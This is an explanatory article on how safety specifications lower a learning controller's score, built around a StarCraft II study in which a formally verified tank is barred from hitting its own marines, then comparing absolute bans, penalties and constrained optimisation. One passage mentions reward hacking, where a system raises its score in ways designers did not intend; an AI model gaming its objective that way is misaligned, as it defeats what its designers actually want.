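# Safety Specifications That Reduce Task Performance

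## Objectives, safety specifications and the cost of obeying a rule

A safety specification is a precise statement of behaviour that a machine must never show, whatever the gain. Engineers write such statements for controllers that learn by trial and error, and obeying one can make a controller worse at its task. In a simulated battle, for example, enemy troops might crowd so tightly around a soldier that a friendly tank could destroy most of them with a single shell, but the shell would also wound the soldier. The program that controls the tank scores each possible shot, and this one scores highest. A separate rule forbids the tank ever to harm its own side. If the program obeys the rule, the tank holds its fire and the enemy troops survive to attack again. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023), in *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, staged a scene of this kind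 in StarCraft II, and the tank's side lost with the rule in force.

### Scores, policies and specifications

The number in the scene is the task objective, the quantity that designers optimise a controller to raise. Researchers also call it reward, fitness or score. In the StarCraft II study, it rises with each soldier alive at the end and with the remaining health of the tank's side. It falls with the enemy's remaining health and, slightly, with the time taken. A wound from the tank's own shell lowers the objective as much as an equal wound from the enemy, because the formula does not account for who fired.

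A policy maps what a controller observes to what it does. For the tank, the observations are the positions and health of nearby units, and the action is to fire at one of them or hold. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy by trial and error. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a loop in which the learner picks an action and the environment returns a reward and an observation of the new situation. Over many episodes, the learner works out a policy that makes the expected reward as large as it can. Battles involve chance, so the same policy can do well on one run and badly on the next. A policy's score therefore means its average score.

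The safety specification is separate from this loop. It classifies behaviour as permitted or forbidden, and according to the survey article, it does so independently of the learning objective. A designer could instead deduct points for every friendly hit, but a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh that penalty, whereas no gain makes forbidden behaviour acceptable under the specification.

Designers usually test a policy to check that it obeys a rule. But a tank that fights a thousand test battles without hitting a friendly could still hit one in the next. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a specification for every input in a stated range. In *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) describe software that carries out such proofs once engineers have put both the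 system and the requirement into logical form. They judged such guarantees too difficult in general for neural networks over a continuous range of inputs, and worked with small networks of a simple kind.

If the proof fails, the software can return a counterexample, an input for which the system breaks the specification. For example, the tank might fire on an enemy at full health when one friendly soldier is at the edge of the blast. The designer then repairs the policy and tries the proof again. Even a successful proof applies only to the model. The survey article points out that a system may provably avoid every state marked "collision" and still have a camera that misclassifies what is in front of it. A proof about the tank likewise assumes that its sensors can tell a friend from an enemy.

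Certification is an authority's decision, based on documented evidence, that operators may use a system for a stated purpose. That evidence can include a proof of compliance.

### Safety and liveness

In computer science, "safety" has a technical meaning that is both narrower and wider than the everyday one. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) built on earlier work by Leslie Lamport to give the definitions that the field still uses. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. If a run of the system violates it, the violation occurs at an identifiable moment, such as when the shell wounds the soldier, and nothing that follows can repair it. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, for instance that the tank destroys the enemy. No finite stretch of behaviour can violate this, because however long the tank has been silent, it may still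 open fire.

Under these definitions, a deadline is a safety property. The survey article gives the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes. If it has not arrived by then, the failure is final. The computer scientist Butler Lampson makes the same point in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) about a result that a user needs within two seconds.

A tank that never fires cannot break a rule against friendly fire. The rule has the form "if a shot would harm a friend, do not fire", and this tank does not fire in any situation, however many friends stand near the target. The same holds for any other rule against harm from the tank's own shells. Lampson states the general point: "Code that does nothing satisfies every safety spec." Deadlines are the exception in practice, because time passes whether or not the code acts, so a tank that never fires would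 break a rule to clear the field within ten minutes.

Researchers working on vehicles and robots have met the same problem. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) warns that a policy that never moves any car would count as safe, and would even pass a minimal liveness test unless the designers added further conditions. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) calls safety and liveness diametrically opposed, because liveness requires motion and safety may inhibit it.

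Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. A commander wants no friendly unit to be hit before the enemy is defeated, which is a safety property, and wants the enemy to be defeated eventually, which is a liveness property. The specification in the tank scene contains the safety property, while victory is left to the task objective. A tank that never fires can therefore be proven to meet the specification and still be useless in battle.

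### The price of a rule

Write Π for the set of all policies open to the designer and J(π) for the average score of a policy π. A rule strikes out every policy that breaks it and leaves a smaller set, Π_safe. It adds no policy that was not there before. It follows that

the largest J(π) in Π_safe ≤ the largest J(π) in Π.

The performance lost to a rule is the best achievable score without the rule minus the best achievable score with it. This loss can be zero but never negative, because every option the rule allows is also available without it.

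Whether obeying a rule lowers performance depends on the task as much as on the rule. The table gives invented average scores for four policies in two kinds of battle, and we assume that no other policy does better.

| Policy | Obeys the rule? | Enemy on open ground | Enemy among the tank's own soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest-scoring shot, whoever stands near | No | 90 | 80 |
| Fire only when no friendly soldier is within the blast | Yes | 90 | 50 |
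| Fire only when every friendly soldier is at least twice that far away | Yes | 75 | 35 |
| Never fire | Yes | 20 | 5 |
| **Price of the rule** | | 90 − 90 = 0 | 80 − 50 = 30 |

On open ground, the first two policies tie for the best score. The rule excludes the first, which would hit a friend if the occasion arose, but the second obeys the rule and scores just as well, so the rule does not lower the best achievable score. In the close fight, the only best policy breaks the rule, and obeying it lowers the best achievable score by 30. In general, the gap between the best score overall and the best score under the rule is zero if at least one best policy obeys the rule. If none does, the gap must be positive, because a zero gap would make the best obedient policy one of the best policies overall.

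A designer who chooses the double distance in the close fight ends up 45 points below the top score. The rule accounts for only 30 of those points, and the other 15 are an avoidable loss from a margin that the rule doesn't require. The silent tank scores only 5 but always obeys, so the rule can reduce the best score by at most 80 − 5 = 75. A rule with a deadline has no such upper bound, and there may be no policy that obeys it, in which case the loss is undefined. The survey article advises lowering the safety requirement in that situation, if possible. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) falls back on the least risky actions available.

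Adding up the performance lost to each rule separately can give a badly wrong estimate of the loss from all the rules together. Suppose the tank can reach the battle by two equally good roads. A rule that closes either road alone doesn't reduce performance, but having one such rule for each road keeps the tank from reaching the battle. A stricter version of a rule, however, always reduces performance at least as much as the milder version, because it allows only a subset of the policies that the milder version allows.

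Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning permits a limited amount of unsafe behaviour rather than banning it outright. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training methods, defines the permitted policies as those whose expected total cost stays at or below a limit. If each friendly hit has a cost of one and the limit is zero, this is the tank's rule. For limits above zero, *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every best policy without the rule exceeds the limit, then every best policy under the rule has an expected cost exactly at the limit. If a policy's cost were below the limit, the designer could mix in a little of a higher-scoring, rule-breaking policy and raise the average score while staying within the limit, so the original policy could not have been the best. The proof assumes finitely many situations and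 actions and a free choice among all policies. If the tank were allowed an average of one friendly hit per hundred battles, perfect optimisation would produce an actual average of one per hundred.

In practice, obeying a safety rule tends to lower the score when the score and the rule concern different things. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) gives the example of a car whose reward depends only on arriving with enough fuel, while the rule concerns collisions. A learner may then accept a small risk of collision to avoid a long detour that uses more fuel. But a detour doesn't always reduce the reward much. In the bridge-crossing tasks of *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the best route without the rule runs straight ahead, but the rule makes that route too risky, so the learner has to find a bridge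 or a way around a field of lava. It still reached an average return of 1 or almost 1, which suggests that the rule reduced the return by little or nothing, although training took significantly longer. In a media-streaming task, however, the same study reports a trade-off between safety and reward.

### Imperfect training and imperfect scores

The inequality compares the best possible policies, but in most real tasks people have only the policy the learner found in training. A rule can improve that policy by keeping the learner away from mistakes. The survey article reports two demonstrations with a simulated delivery drone. In the first, a second drone tries to collide with it. The learner without a rule eventually reached a similar reward to the learner that could not collide, but took far longer. In the second, wind pushes the drone towards buildings, and the experimenters compared no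 rule with rules that tolerated a risk of 0, 3 or 5 per cent. The zero-risk rule sent the drone the long way round a building and lowered the final reward. Both of the milder rules produced faster learning and a higher reward than no rule.

That last result is consistent with the inequality, because a restricted learner can outscore an unrestricted one only if the unrestricted one stopped short of the best policy open to it. The demonstrations are also weaker evidence about how much the rules reduce performance than they seem, because the reward in both already included a deduction for violating safety. If the score had ignored crashes, the rules would probably have appeared to reduce performance more. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar benefit for learners that work from a fixed set of recorded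 data. Restricting them to provably safer actions improved average and worst-case performance in most of their experiments, particularly when data were scarce, which is where an unrestricted learner has most room for error. According to the survey article, however, a restrictive rule may hinder the exploration through which a learner discovers good policies.

A second reason not to treat the score lost to a rule as the harm it does is that the score is a stand-in, usually a rough one, for what people want. Kouskoulas and colleagues write that maximising reward without constraints leads to unintended consequences and to reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways its designers did not intend. They state this as background and do not test it, but the tank's score shows how it could happen. It treats a wound from a friendly shell like any other wound, and it leaves out whatever happens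 after the battle. An army might care a good deal whether its own side fired the shell, if only because soldiers who have seen a tank shell their comrades may refuse to fight beside it. Suppose its commanders, taking all this into account, would value the first policy in the close fight at 40 and the second at 55. The rule then lowers the score by 30 but raises the real value of the result by 15.

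This gain is possible only because the designer optimised the score rather than the real value. If the designer could write down the real value and optimise it directly, the inequality would apply to it too, and no rule could improve on the best policy. Even when the score and the value differ, the rule does not always help. If the tank holds its fire and the enemy soon kills every soldier it spared, the rule may have lowered both the score and the value.

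## The StarCraft II study of a tank forbidden to hit its own side

Ernest, Arnett and Phillips published the study behind the tank example, *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, in March 2023. All three worked for Thales Avionics, part of a French defence and aerospace group, and used two software packages that the company sells. They aimed to show that engineers can train a controller for a combat game, follow its reasoning in words and prove that it obeys written rules. They did not set out to measure how much a rule reduces performance. Their evidence of such a reduction comes from a single staged fight under the strictest of four rules.

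### The battle and the controller

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players normally gather resources, build bases and raise armies. The study uses only one short fight. Six marines (ordinary infantry), a medivac (an aircraft that heals them) and a siege tank face 16 zerglings, which are fast, insect-like creatures that attack at close quarters. The tank stays in "siege mode" throughout, so it cannot move or hit anything very near it, but its shells do more damage and travel further. Each shell also does "splash damage", which harms anything near the target, including friendly units.

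The fight is hard for the human ground force to win. When the game's built-in controllers command both sides, the force dies and at least seven zerglings survive on average. A skilled player can win, but usually with notable losses.

Ernest et al. (2023) built their controller from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, a marine with 30 per cent health might count as "low" to a large degree and "moderate" to a small one. The controller's rules use these labels. One rule might be to bid very high for a zergling if its health is very low and no marine is attacking it yet. Several rules usually apply at once, each to a different degree, and the controller blends their results into one number between 0 and 1. An engineer can explain any decision in words by looking up which rule counted most.

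Most decisions work like an auction. A marine bids on each zergling based on the zergling's health and how many marines are already assigned to it, then shoots at the one with the highest bid. The medivac bids similarly on the units it could heal, based on their health and how fast they are losing it. The tank uses three groups of rules. The first rates how effective a shot would be, based on the target's health and the splash damage to other enemies. The second rates how safe the shot would be, based on the splash damage to friendly units and the health of the weakest friendly unit in the blast. The third weighs effectiveness against safety to produce the bid.

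The tank shoots at the target with the highest bid if that bid exceeds 0.50, and otherwise holds its fire. An engineer can therefore express a ban on certain shots as a numerical requirement that their bids stay below 0.50.

### Training and the score

A genetic algorithm trained the controller. It scored a population of 60 candidate controllers in the game, then produced the next generation by recombining the better ones and making random changes. Training ran for 50 generations, and each candidate fought three times per generation, for a total of 9,000 fights. Because luck affects every fight, only the worst of a candidate's three scores counted. A controller that won twice and lost once was therefore scored as a loser, so the training favoured more cautious tactics than averaging the scores would have.

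The score for one fight was

25 × marines alive + friendly health remaining − enemy health remaining − time steps ÷ 100.

The paper's text gives 50 points for each surviving marine, but the formula has 25, and only 25 fits the published result. The best candidate scored 389.49:

| Part of the score | Points |
|---|---|
| 4 surviving marines × 25 | 100.00 |
| Friendly health remaining | 292.00 |
| Enemy health remaining | 0.00 |
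| 251 time steps ÷ 100 | −2.51 |
| **Total** | **389.49** |

Four of the six marines survived that fight, so the 100 points work out to 25 per surviving marine. The controller gave more than 70 commands per second, a rate no person could match, in a battle that lasts between five and nine seconds. The paper describes its performance as likely superhuman, though this depends heavily on which human it is compared with.

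Choosing a readable controller may also have reduced performance slightly. The tank's three groups of rules contain 75 rules in total. The researchers also trained a version with a single group of 625 rules for the tank. This version can reproduce anything the 75-rule version does, so its best possible score is at least as high. It scored slightly higher after the same amount of training, although repeating the training could reverse so small a difference. The researchers kept the 75-rule version because it was easier to verify and explain. When they put every decision for every unit into one group, the controller needed about 4.2 million rules, even after they reduced the number of labels to fit the computer's memory, and it performed far worse.

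### Four specifications and their thresholds

Each specification started as an English sentence. The researchers replaced words such as "very low" with numbers, using the point at which the controller's own label fully applies. Every quantity runs from 0 to 1. The researchers then passed the formula to JKind, a formal verification program.

| Specification | Situation | Required bid | After training |
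|---|---|---|---|
| Healing | The marine's health is above 0.75 and he is taking no damage | Below 0.25 | Violated |
| Marine firing | The target's health is below 0.15 and another marine has already bid to attack it | Below 0.25 | Satisfied |
| Tank firing | The shot would splash a friend, the weakest friend in the blast has between 0.15 and 0.40 of his health, and the shot's effectiveness is below 0.75 | Below 0.50 | Violated |
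| Ban on friendly splash damage | The shot would splash any friend | Below 0.50 | Violated |

All four specifications set only an upper limit on a bid, so a controller that bid zero for everything would satisfy them all, just as a tank that never fires would satisfy the rule against hitting its own side.

For the healing specification, JKind found a counterexample in which the medivac bid 0.3 for a marine in perfect health and under no attack. The error came from one rule, which gave such a marine a "low" bid, and the repair changed "low" to "very low". In a test fight, two wounded marines and a medivac then faced two healthy zerglings. Before the repair, the medivac healed the less wounded marine in the moments before contact. The other marine died, and the one it had healed barely survived. After the repair, the medivac healed the more badly wounded marine first, and both lived.

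Obeying the specification therefore gave a better result than ignoring it, which was possible because training had not found the best policy. The specification amounts to sound tactical advice, that a medic should not waste effort on healthy units. The controller had not learned this in 9,000 fights, perhaps partly because all of them were the same battle. According to the paper, most applications would train on a range of scenarios.

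The marine firing specification is also good tactics, since it discourages several marines from shooting at a zergling that is almost dead. The trained controller already satisfied it, although no one had built it in, and JKind proved this for every input. In the accompanying demonstration, two marines beat six weakened zerglings without losing a marine.

The proofs for the medivac and the marines limit their bids, but this doesn't always determine what the units do, because they choose the option with the highest bid, however low it is. A marine could still fire at a nearly dead zergling that a comrade is attacking if every other target gets an even lower bid. The tank, by contrast, doesn't shoot if the bid is below 0.50, so limiting its bid also limits what it does.

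### The rule that spares some wounded marines

The tank firing specification allows the tank to endanger a wounded marine only when the shot would do very high damage to the enemy. JKind found a shot that violated this rule. The target had 0.583 of its health, the splash damage was 0.75 to enemies and 0.35 to friendly units, and the weakest friendly unit in the blast had 0.25 of its health. The controller's scores for effectiveness and safety were both 0.5, and its bid was 0.55, so the tank would have fired.

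Since 0.55 is only slightly too high, the paper suggests that the controller may have been close to obeying the rule. A single counterexample is weak support for that, because JKind looks for any input that breaks the formula, not necessarily the one that breaks it by the widest margin.

To repair the controller, the researchers lowered its safety ratings in general until JKind could prove that it complied. This can also make the tank hold its fire when the specification would let it shoot. The paper reports no new score for the battle against 16 zerglings after this or any other repair, so the effect on performance is unknown.

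The specification itself has a weakness, because it relies on the controller's rating of how effective a shot is. An engineer could satisfy the formula by making the controller rate more shots as very effective, without preventing any of them. The researchers changed the safety ratings instead, so that the labels would keep a sensible meaning.

The test of the repair pitted a tank and two marines against six zerglings. Before the repair, the trained tank fires a safe first shot while the zerglings are still too far away to attack anyone. By the time it can fire again, three zerglings have surrounded one marine, who is close to death. The second shot kills him and two of the zerglings. The last zergling attacks the other marine, who starts at full health. He is about to win when the tank's third shot kills them both. The repaired tank takes the same first two shots but withholds the third,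 and the second marine defeats the zergling.

### The ban on any friendly splash damage

The strictest specification forbids splash damage to friendly units, whatever their health. Any controller that obeys it also obeys the tank firing specification, because such a controller bids below 0.50 for every shot that would hit a friendly unit. The trained controller failed with the same counterexample as before. The researchers adjusted its rules by hand until JKind could prove compliance, then reran the fight with two marines and six zerglings.

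The tank again opens with a safe shot. When the zerglings crowd around the first marine, the tank holds its fire, and they kill him and then the other marine. The tank cannot hit targets close to it, so it has no defence against the remaining zerglings, and the mission fails.

| Version of the tank | Marines killed by the tank | Marines alive at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 2 | 0 | Victory |
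| Repaired to the tank firing specification | 1 | 1 | Victory |
| Adjusted to the ban on friendly splash damage | 0 | 0 | Defeat |

The paper gives no scores for these fights, but the formula can rank them if the tank's health is about the same in the two victories. The tank firing specification, the more limited rule, produces the best score because a surviving marine adds 25 points plus his remaining health. The trained controller comes next. The total ban loses the battle and produces the worst score, because no marine survives and the living zerglings count against the tank's side.

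Ernest et al. accept that outcome. They write that the ban held "even if it would lead to the death of the entire force", and they compare it with speed limits and with certification standards that may weaken a control system. In the demonstration, both marines die and the tank can no longer defend itself, but Ernest et al. don't report that the tank was destroyed.

The study did not measure how much the ban reduces the tank side's performance. It shows one fight for each version of the tank, in a game where luck affects the result. It does not report how often the tank's side would lose if the fight were repeated, or how the tank would do under the ban in the battle it was trained for. The controller was also adjusted by hand instead of being retrained under the ban, so the marines kept the tactics they had learned alongside a tank that would shell them. Retraining might have found tactics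 that suit a tank that avoids hitting its own side.

The demonstration may overstate how much the ban reduces the tank's performance. Siege tanks in StarCraft II have no built-in way to hold their fire, so the demonstration used an off-screen building as a substitute target. If the tank has to reload after shooting at the building, as it does after any other shot, it could miss a safe shot at the zerglings a moment later, which a tank that had held its fire could have taken.

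The same limitation might help explain why the trained tank broke both of its specifications. The paper mentions the building only when describing the tank demonstrations. If the tank had no way to hold its fire in the training battle, it could not have learned there when to do so.

There is still good reason to expect the ban to reduce performance substantially in fights like this one. Zerglings have to get close to a marine to hurt him, and at that range a shell aimed at them will usually hit him too. In the training battle they start close to the marines, so a tank under the ban might get few useful shots after the first.

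### Who fired the shot

The score falls by 25 + *h* when a marine with *h* points of health left dies, whether the enemy or the tank kills him. A tank shot that kills him still raises the score at that moment if it takes more than 25 + *h* points of health from the enemy. If the marine has 5 points left and the shell removes 60 points from the zerglings around him, the score falls by 30 and rises by 60, a net gain of 30. If the zerglings would have killed him anyway, the 30-point loss would have happened without the shot, so the shot's eventual gain is the full 60.

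The ban covers only harm from the tank's own shells. If the tank holds its fire and the zerglings kill both marines, it has obeyed the ban, even though its side has lost every soldier the ban protected. A shot that saved both marines would violate the ban if it did them a single point of splash damage. Better training cannot remove this difference between the ban and the score, which counts deaths from any cause.

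The tank's second shot in the staged fight killed a dying marine together with two of the three zerglings around him. The score can reward a shot like this, but the tank firing specification forbids it. The third shot, by contrast, killed a marine who was about to defeat the last zergling. It lowered the score by 25 points plus his remaining health and gained at most a slightly earlier finish. Avoiding that shot would have both improved the score and satisfied the specification, but the trained controller had failed to learn this.

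The tank firing specification permits the second shot because it applies only when the weakest friendly unit in the blast has between 15% and 40% of its health. The repaired tank kills the dying marine, as the trained tank did. One of the paper's captions calls this marine healthy, but the main text describes his health as very low, and the caption for the repaired tank describes him as near death.

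The paper does not explain the lower limit. The reason may be that a marine in that state will die whatever the tank does, so holding fire would gain nothing. That is plausible for a marine surrounded by three zerglings with no medic in the fight, but less plausible in the training battle, where a medivac might still save him.

The specification depends only on the health of the weakest friend in the blast, so a badly wounded marine can remove the protection of a healthier one. A marine with 0.30 of his health near the target is protected from all but the most effective shots. If a marine with 0.10 then moves in beside him, the lowest value falls below 0.15 and the tank may shell them both. The specification also gives no protection when the weakest friend in the blast is above 0.40. Protecting every marine below 0.40 would remove the gap at the bottom of the range, but it would also forbid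 the tank's second shot unless that shot was effective enough to qualify for the exception.

### What the proof covers

JKind's proof covers only the fuzzy controller. It shows that whenever the input for friendly splash damage is above zero, the bid is below 0.50, whatever the other inputs are. The paper's formula for the ban omits the "always" symbol that the other three formulas contain, so read literally it applies only at the first moment of a battle. This appears to make no practical difference, because the tank's rules depend only on the current inputs, so a controller that obeys the formula for every input will obey it at every moment.

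The proof does not cover the other software that has to supply those inputs and turn the bids into orders. Before the controller can bid, that software must work out which units stand near the target and how much damage each would take. In StarCraft II, the game supplies the units' positions and health. On a real tank, the most dangerous sensor error would be to miss a friendly soldier. The input for friendly splash damage would then be zero, the ban would not apply, and the tank could fire at him without violating the formula. A small error could also remove a marine's protection under the tank firing specification, for example if the sensors put his health at 0.14 when it is really 0.16.

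The specification also doesn't account for movement. The controller bids based on where units are at one moment, but a real shell takes time to arrive, and a soldier can step into the blast area before it lands. The marines in this study move constantly because the controller has them reposition between shots. To cover such cases, the designer would need to forecast where friendly units could be when the shell lands and include that forecast in the specification. The tank would then hold its fire more often.

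The proof also cannot show that any marine will survive the battle, because it covers each decision separately and does not model how zerglings move, how much damage they do or how quickly the tank reloads. The tank that lost the staged fight had passed verification. Ernest et al. propose adding parts of the game's dynamics to the model, so that an engineer could check whether the tank's side can lose any units or prove a minimum number of survivors. They expect this to be much harder than verifying the controller alone.

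The European Space Agency's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) describes a project that worked on proofs of this broader kind. The project analyses a spacecraft controller together with the equations for relative motion, and identifies regions in which every trajectory meets the mission's tolerances. Those equations are well understood, but a model of a battle would also have to cover everything the enemy might do.

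### Work since 2023

No follow-up study seems to have measured how much the ban reduces performance. In January 2025, Nicholas Ernest's publication list in dblp, a large computer science bibliography, still ended in 2023. The latest paper on that list by the same three authors compares ways of explaining a fuzzy system's predictions of wine quality. In July 2026, the publisher's page for *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* still showed no citations.

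Thales has continued to develop the method commercially. In *AI toolkit for civil and military critical decisions*, it advertises the method for air defence, collaborative combat and fighter aircraft, and promises that formal verification is part of the design process. According to the University of Cincinnati's *UC celebrates partnership with Thales* (2026), the company opened a shared research workspace there in April 2026, and Ernest was still chief architect at Thales Avionics. NAFIPS, the North American Fuzzy Information Processing Society, presents the partnership as evidence that fuzzy logic offers a credible path to AI that authorities can certify. The society is not neutral, since Thales sponsored its 2026 conference and Ernest is its president-elect. None of these accounts includes a new trial of the tank or a score for a controller retrained under the ban.

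## Absolute rules, penalties and ranked rules

The ban on friendly splash damage in the StarCraft II study was an absolute rule, because no gain in score could justify breaking it. A designer could instead penalize each friendly hit, or include the ban in a set of ranked rules, where the controller may break a lower rule only to keep a higher one. All three approaches discourage a tank from shelling its own soldiers, but they can lead to different decisions when holding fire would hurt performance.

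### One decision under each kind of rule

In an invented example, enemy troops are closing in on six soldiers, and a friendly tank can fire one shell. The shell will certainly kill one of the six, but it will also break up the attack, leaving the enemy only a 10 per cent chance of killing the other five. Firing therefore loses 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 soldiers on average. If the tank doesn't fire, the enemy kills either all six or none. The probability that all six die is 0.6 in situation A, an expected loss of 3.6 soldiers, and 0.95 in situation B, an expected loss of 5.7.

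If the task objective is to lose as few soldiers as possible, the tank should fire in both situations. An absolute rule makes it hold its fire in both, which loses 3.6 − 1.5 = 2.1 more lives in A and 5.7 − 1.5 = 4.2 more in B.

If a penalty of three lives for each soldier the tank kills replaces the absolute rule, firing counts as a loss of 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 lives. Holding fire loses only 3.6 in A, so the tank still does not fire there. In B, holding fire loses 5.7, so the tank fires. The penalty changes the result only when holding fire would lose many more lives than firing. Someone who thinks of the ban as a strong preference will want this, but someone who needs a guarantee will object that the penalty fails in the situations where firing saves the most lives.

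When rules are ranked, the tank's choice depends on their order. If "do not hit your own side" ranks above "lose as few soldiers as possible", the tank holds its fire in both situations. If a rule against losing the whole group ranks above the ban on hitting its own side, the tank fires in both, because the chance of total loss is 10 per cent if it fires and 60 or 95 per cent if it doesn't. This order in effect allows an exception to the ban in desperate cases.

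| How the designer writes the rule | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Fire | Fire |
| Absolute rule | Hold | Hold |
| Penalty of 3 lives per friendly death | Hold | Fire |
| Ranked rules, own-side ban on top | Hold | Hold |
| Ranked rules, loss of the whole group on top | Fire | Fire |

Ranking ignores how badly an action breaks the lower rules, which can produce odd results in either direction. Suppose holding fire carried only an 11 per cent chance of losing all six soldiers. The expected loss would be 0.66 soldiers, less than half the loss from firing. A tank that ranks the survival of the group first would still fire, because firing carries a 10 per cent chance of losing the whole group.

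If the ban ranks highest, ranked rules give the same result as an absolute rule as long as some action obeys the ban. They differ when no action obeys every rule. For example, a second rule might require the tank never to leave a group under attack without support. If both rules are absolute, the specification permits the tank neither to fire nor to hold its fire. Ranking the rules resolves the conflict, because the tank then obeys the higher one.

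### How large a penalty has to be

Let *q* be the probability that the enemy kills all six if the tank holds its fire, and let *p* be the penalty for firing. Holding fire is better when 6*q* < 1.5 + *p*, so the penalty has to exceed 6*q* − 1.5, which is 2.1 in A and 4.2 in B. These numbers equal the expected extra lives lost under the absolute rule, because the penalty has to cancel the whole gain from firing. The threshold is highest when *q* is 1, where it reaches 4.5, so a penalty of 5 matches the absolute rule for every value of *q*.

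The bound on the penalty depends on how much is at stake. With 60 soldiers instead of six and the same chances, firing would lose 1 + 0.1 × 59 = 6.9 on average and holding fire could lose 60, so the penalty would have to exceed 53.1. To set a penalty large enough that breaking the rule is never worthwhile, the designer has to know the largest gain that breaking it could bring.

In a long task, that gain may consist of many small rewards. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* when they trained simulated fighter aircraft to escape from opponents. An aircraft lost 2 points if it was shot down. In one version of the training, it also gained 0.1 points for each time step it spent more than 13 kilometres from its opponents, so 20 such steps offset being shot down, and an episode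 could last 300 steps. Aircraft trained with rewards of this kind were defeated more often than those trained with penalties alone. The researchers' explanation was that the total could stay positive even after the aircraft had been destroyed.

No finite penalty can prevent every shot that risks a friendly hit if the chance of a hit can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the shell has a probability *ε* of killing one soldier and otherwise saves all six. With a penalty *p*, the expected loss from firing is *ε*(1 + *p*). In situation A, where holding fire loses 3.6, a penalty of 1,000 lives fails to prevent the shot once *ε* falls below about 0.36 per cent, and a penalty of a million lives fails once it falls below about 3.6 in a million. An absolute rule, read strictly, forbids all of these shots.

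A strict ban on any shot that could kill a friend would forbid nearly every shot on a real battlefield, since shells go astray, so designers have to decide which risks to ban. The StarCraft II ban applied whenever the software predicted any splash damage to a friend, regardless of the chance that the prediction was wrong. A designer could instead ban every shot with at least a 1 per cent chance of killing a friend. A large penalty can enforce this ban, because with a penalty of 600 lives any forbidden shot counts as at least 0.01 × 601 = 6.01 lives. But the same penalty would also stop some shots that the ban permits. A shot with a 0.9 per cent risk would count as about 5.4 lives, so in situation A the tank would hold its fire and lose 3.6 soldiers on average to avoid a risk the designer had accepted.

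### Limits and the price of tightening them

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually set a limit on violations and let the training find a suitable penalty. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem in its standard form. With *J*(π) again the average score of a policy π, *C*(π) its expected total cost in violations and *d* the limit, the task is to

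maximise *J*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to combine the score and the limit into one expression, the Lagrangian:

*L*(π, λ) = *J*(π) − λ(*C*(π) − *d*), with λ ≥ 0.

For any fixed multiplier λ, maximising *L* is the same as maximising the score with a penalty of λ per violation, because λ*d* is constant. The remaining step is to find λ*, the value at which the best penalised score equals the best score within the limit.

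That value also tells the designer what a stricter limit would cost. Write *V*(*d*) for the best score under the limit *d*. By the choice of λ*, no policy has a Lagrangian above *V*(*d*), so for every policy

*J*(π) ≤ *V*(*d*) + λ*(*C*(π) − *d*).

If the limit is tightened by a small amount *δ*, every policy that obeys it has *C*(π) ≤ *d* − *δ*, so its score is at most *V*(*d*) − λ\* × *δ*. Tightening the limit by *δ* therefore lowers the best score by at least λ\* × *δ*. By the same inequality, loosening it by *δ* raises the best score by at most that much. The multiplier λ\* is thus the marginal change in the best score per unit change in the limit.

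In the example of the six soldiers, suppose situations A and B are equally common and the limit applies to the average number of soldiers the tank kills per battle. The tank may also choose at random, for instance by firing in half of the B battles.

| Limit on soldiers killed by the tank, per battle | Best policy | Average soldiers lost per battle, from any cause | Extra lives lost per friendly-fire death prevented, if the limit tightens further |
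|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always fire | 1.50 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | Fire only in B | 2.55 | 4.2 |
| 0.25 | Fire in half of the B battles | 3.60 | 4.2 |
| 0 | Never fire | 4.65 | |

As the limit tightens, the tank first gives up its shots in A, where they save the fewest lives. It gives up its shots in B last, and these save twice as many. The lives lost to an absolute rule are therefore concentrated at the strictest limits, and an average over the whole range would hide this.

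A penalty of 3 has the same effect here as a limit of 0.5, because both make the tank fire only in B. If only one battle in ten were a B, the tank would still fire only in those battles under the penalty, and it would kill 0.1 soldiers per battle. The limit of 0.5 would now allow it to fire in many of the A battles too. A designer who sets a penalty decides how many lives a friendly-fire death is worth and accepts whatever number of deaths results, whereas one who sets a limit decides how many deaths to allow and accepts whatever worth that implies.

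The inequality also shows when a penalty can enforce a limit exactly. Suppose the designer deducts *p* for each unit of cost above the limit, and *p* is larger than λ*. A policy that exceeds the limit gains at most λ* per unit of excess and loses *p*, so it scores below *V*(*d*). Hazra and colleagues state a similar theorem for their training method, with the condition that the penalty factor is at least as large as the largest multiplier.

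Their theorem assumes Slater's condition, which requires a policy that hits strictly fewer soldiers than the limit allows. An absolute rule sets the limit at zero, and no policy can hit fewer than zero soldiers, so the theorem does not cover it. In the table, a multiplier of 4.2 works anyway. If the chance of a hit can be arbitrarily small, no multiplier works, because even the slightest risk would save about 3.6 soldiers in situation A, and the number saved per unit of risk would have no upper bound.

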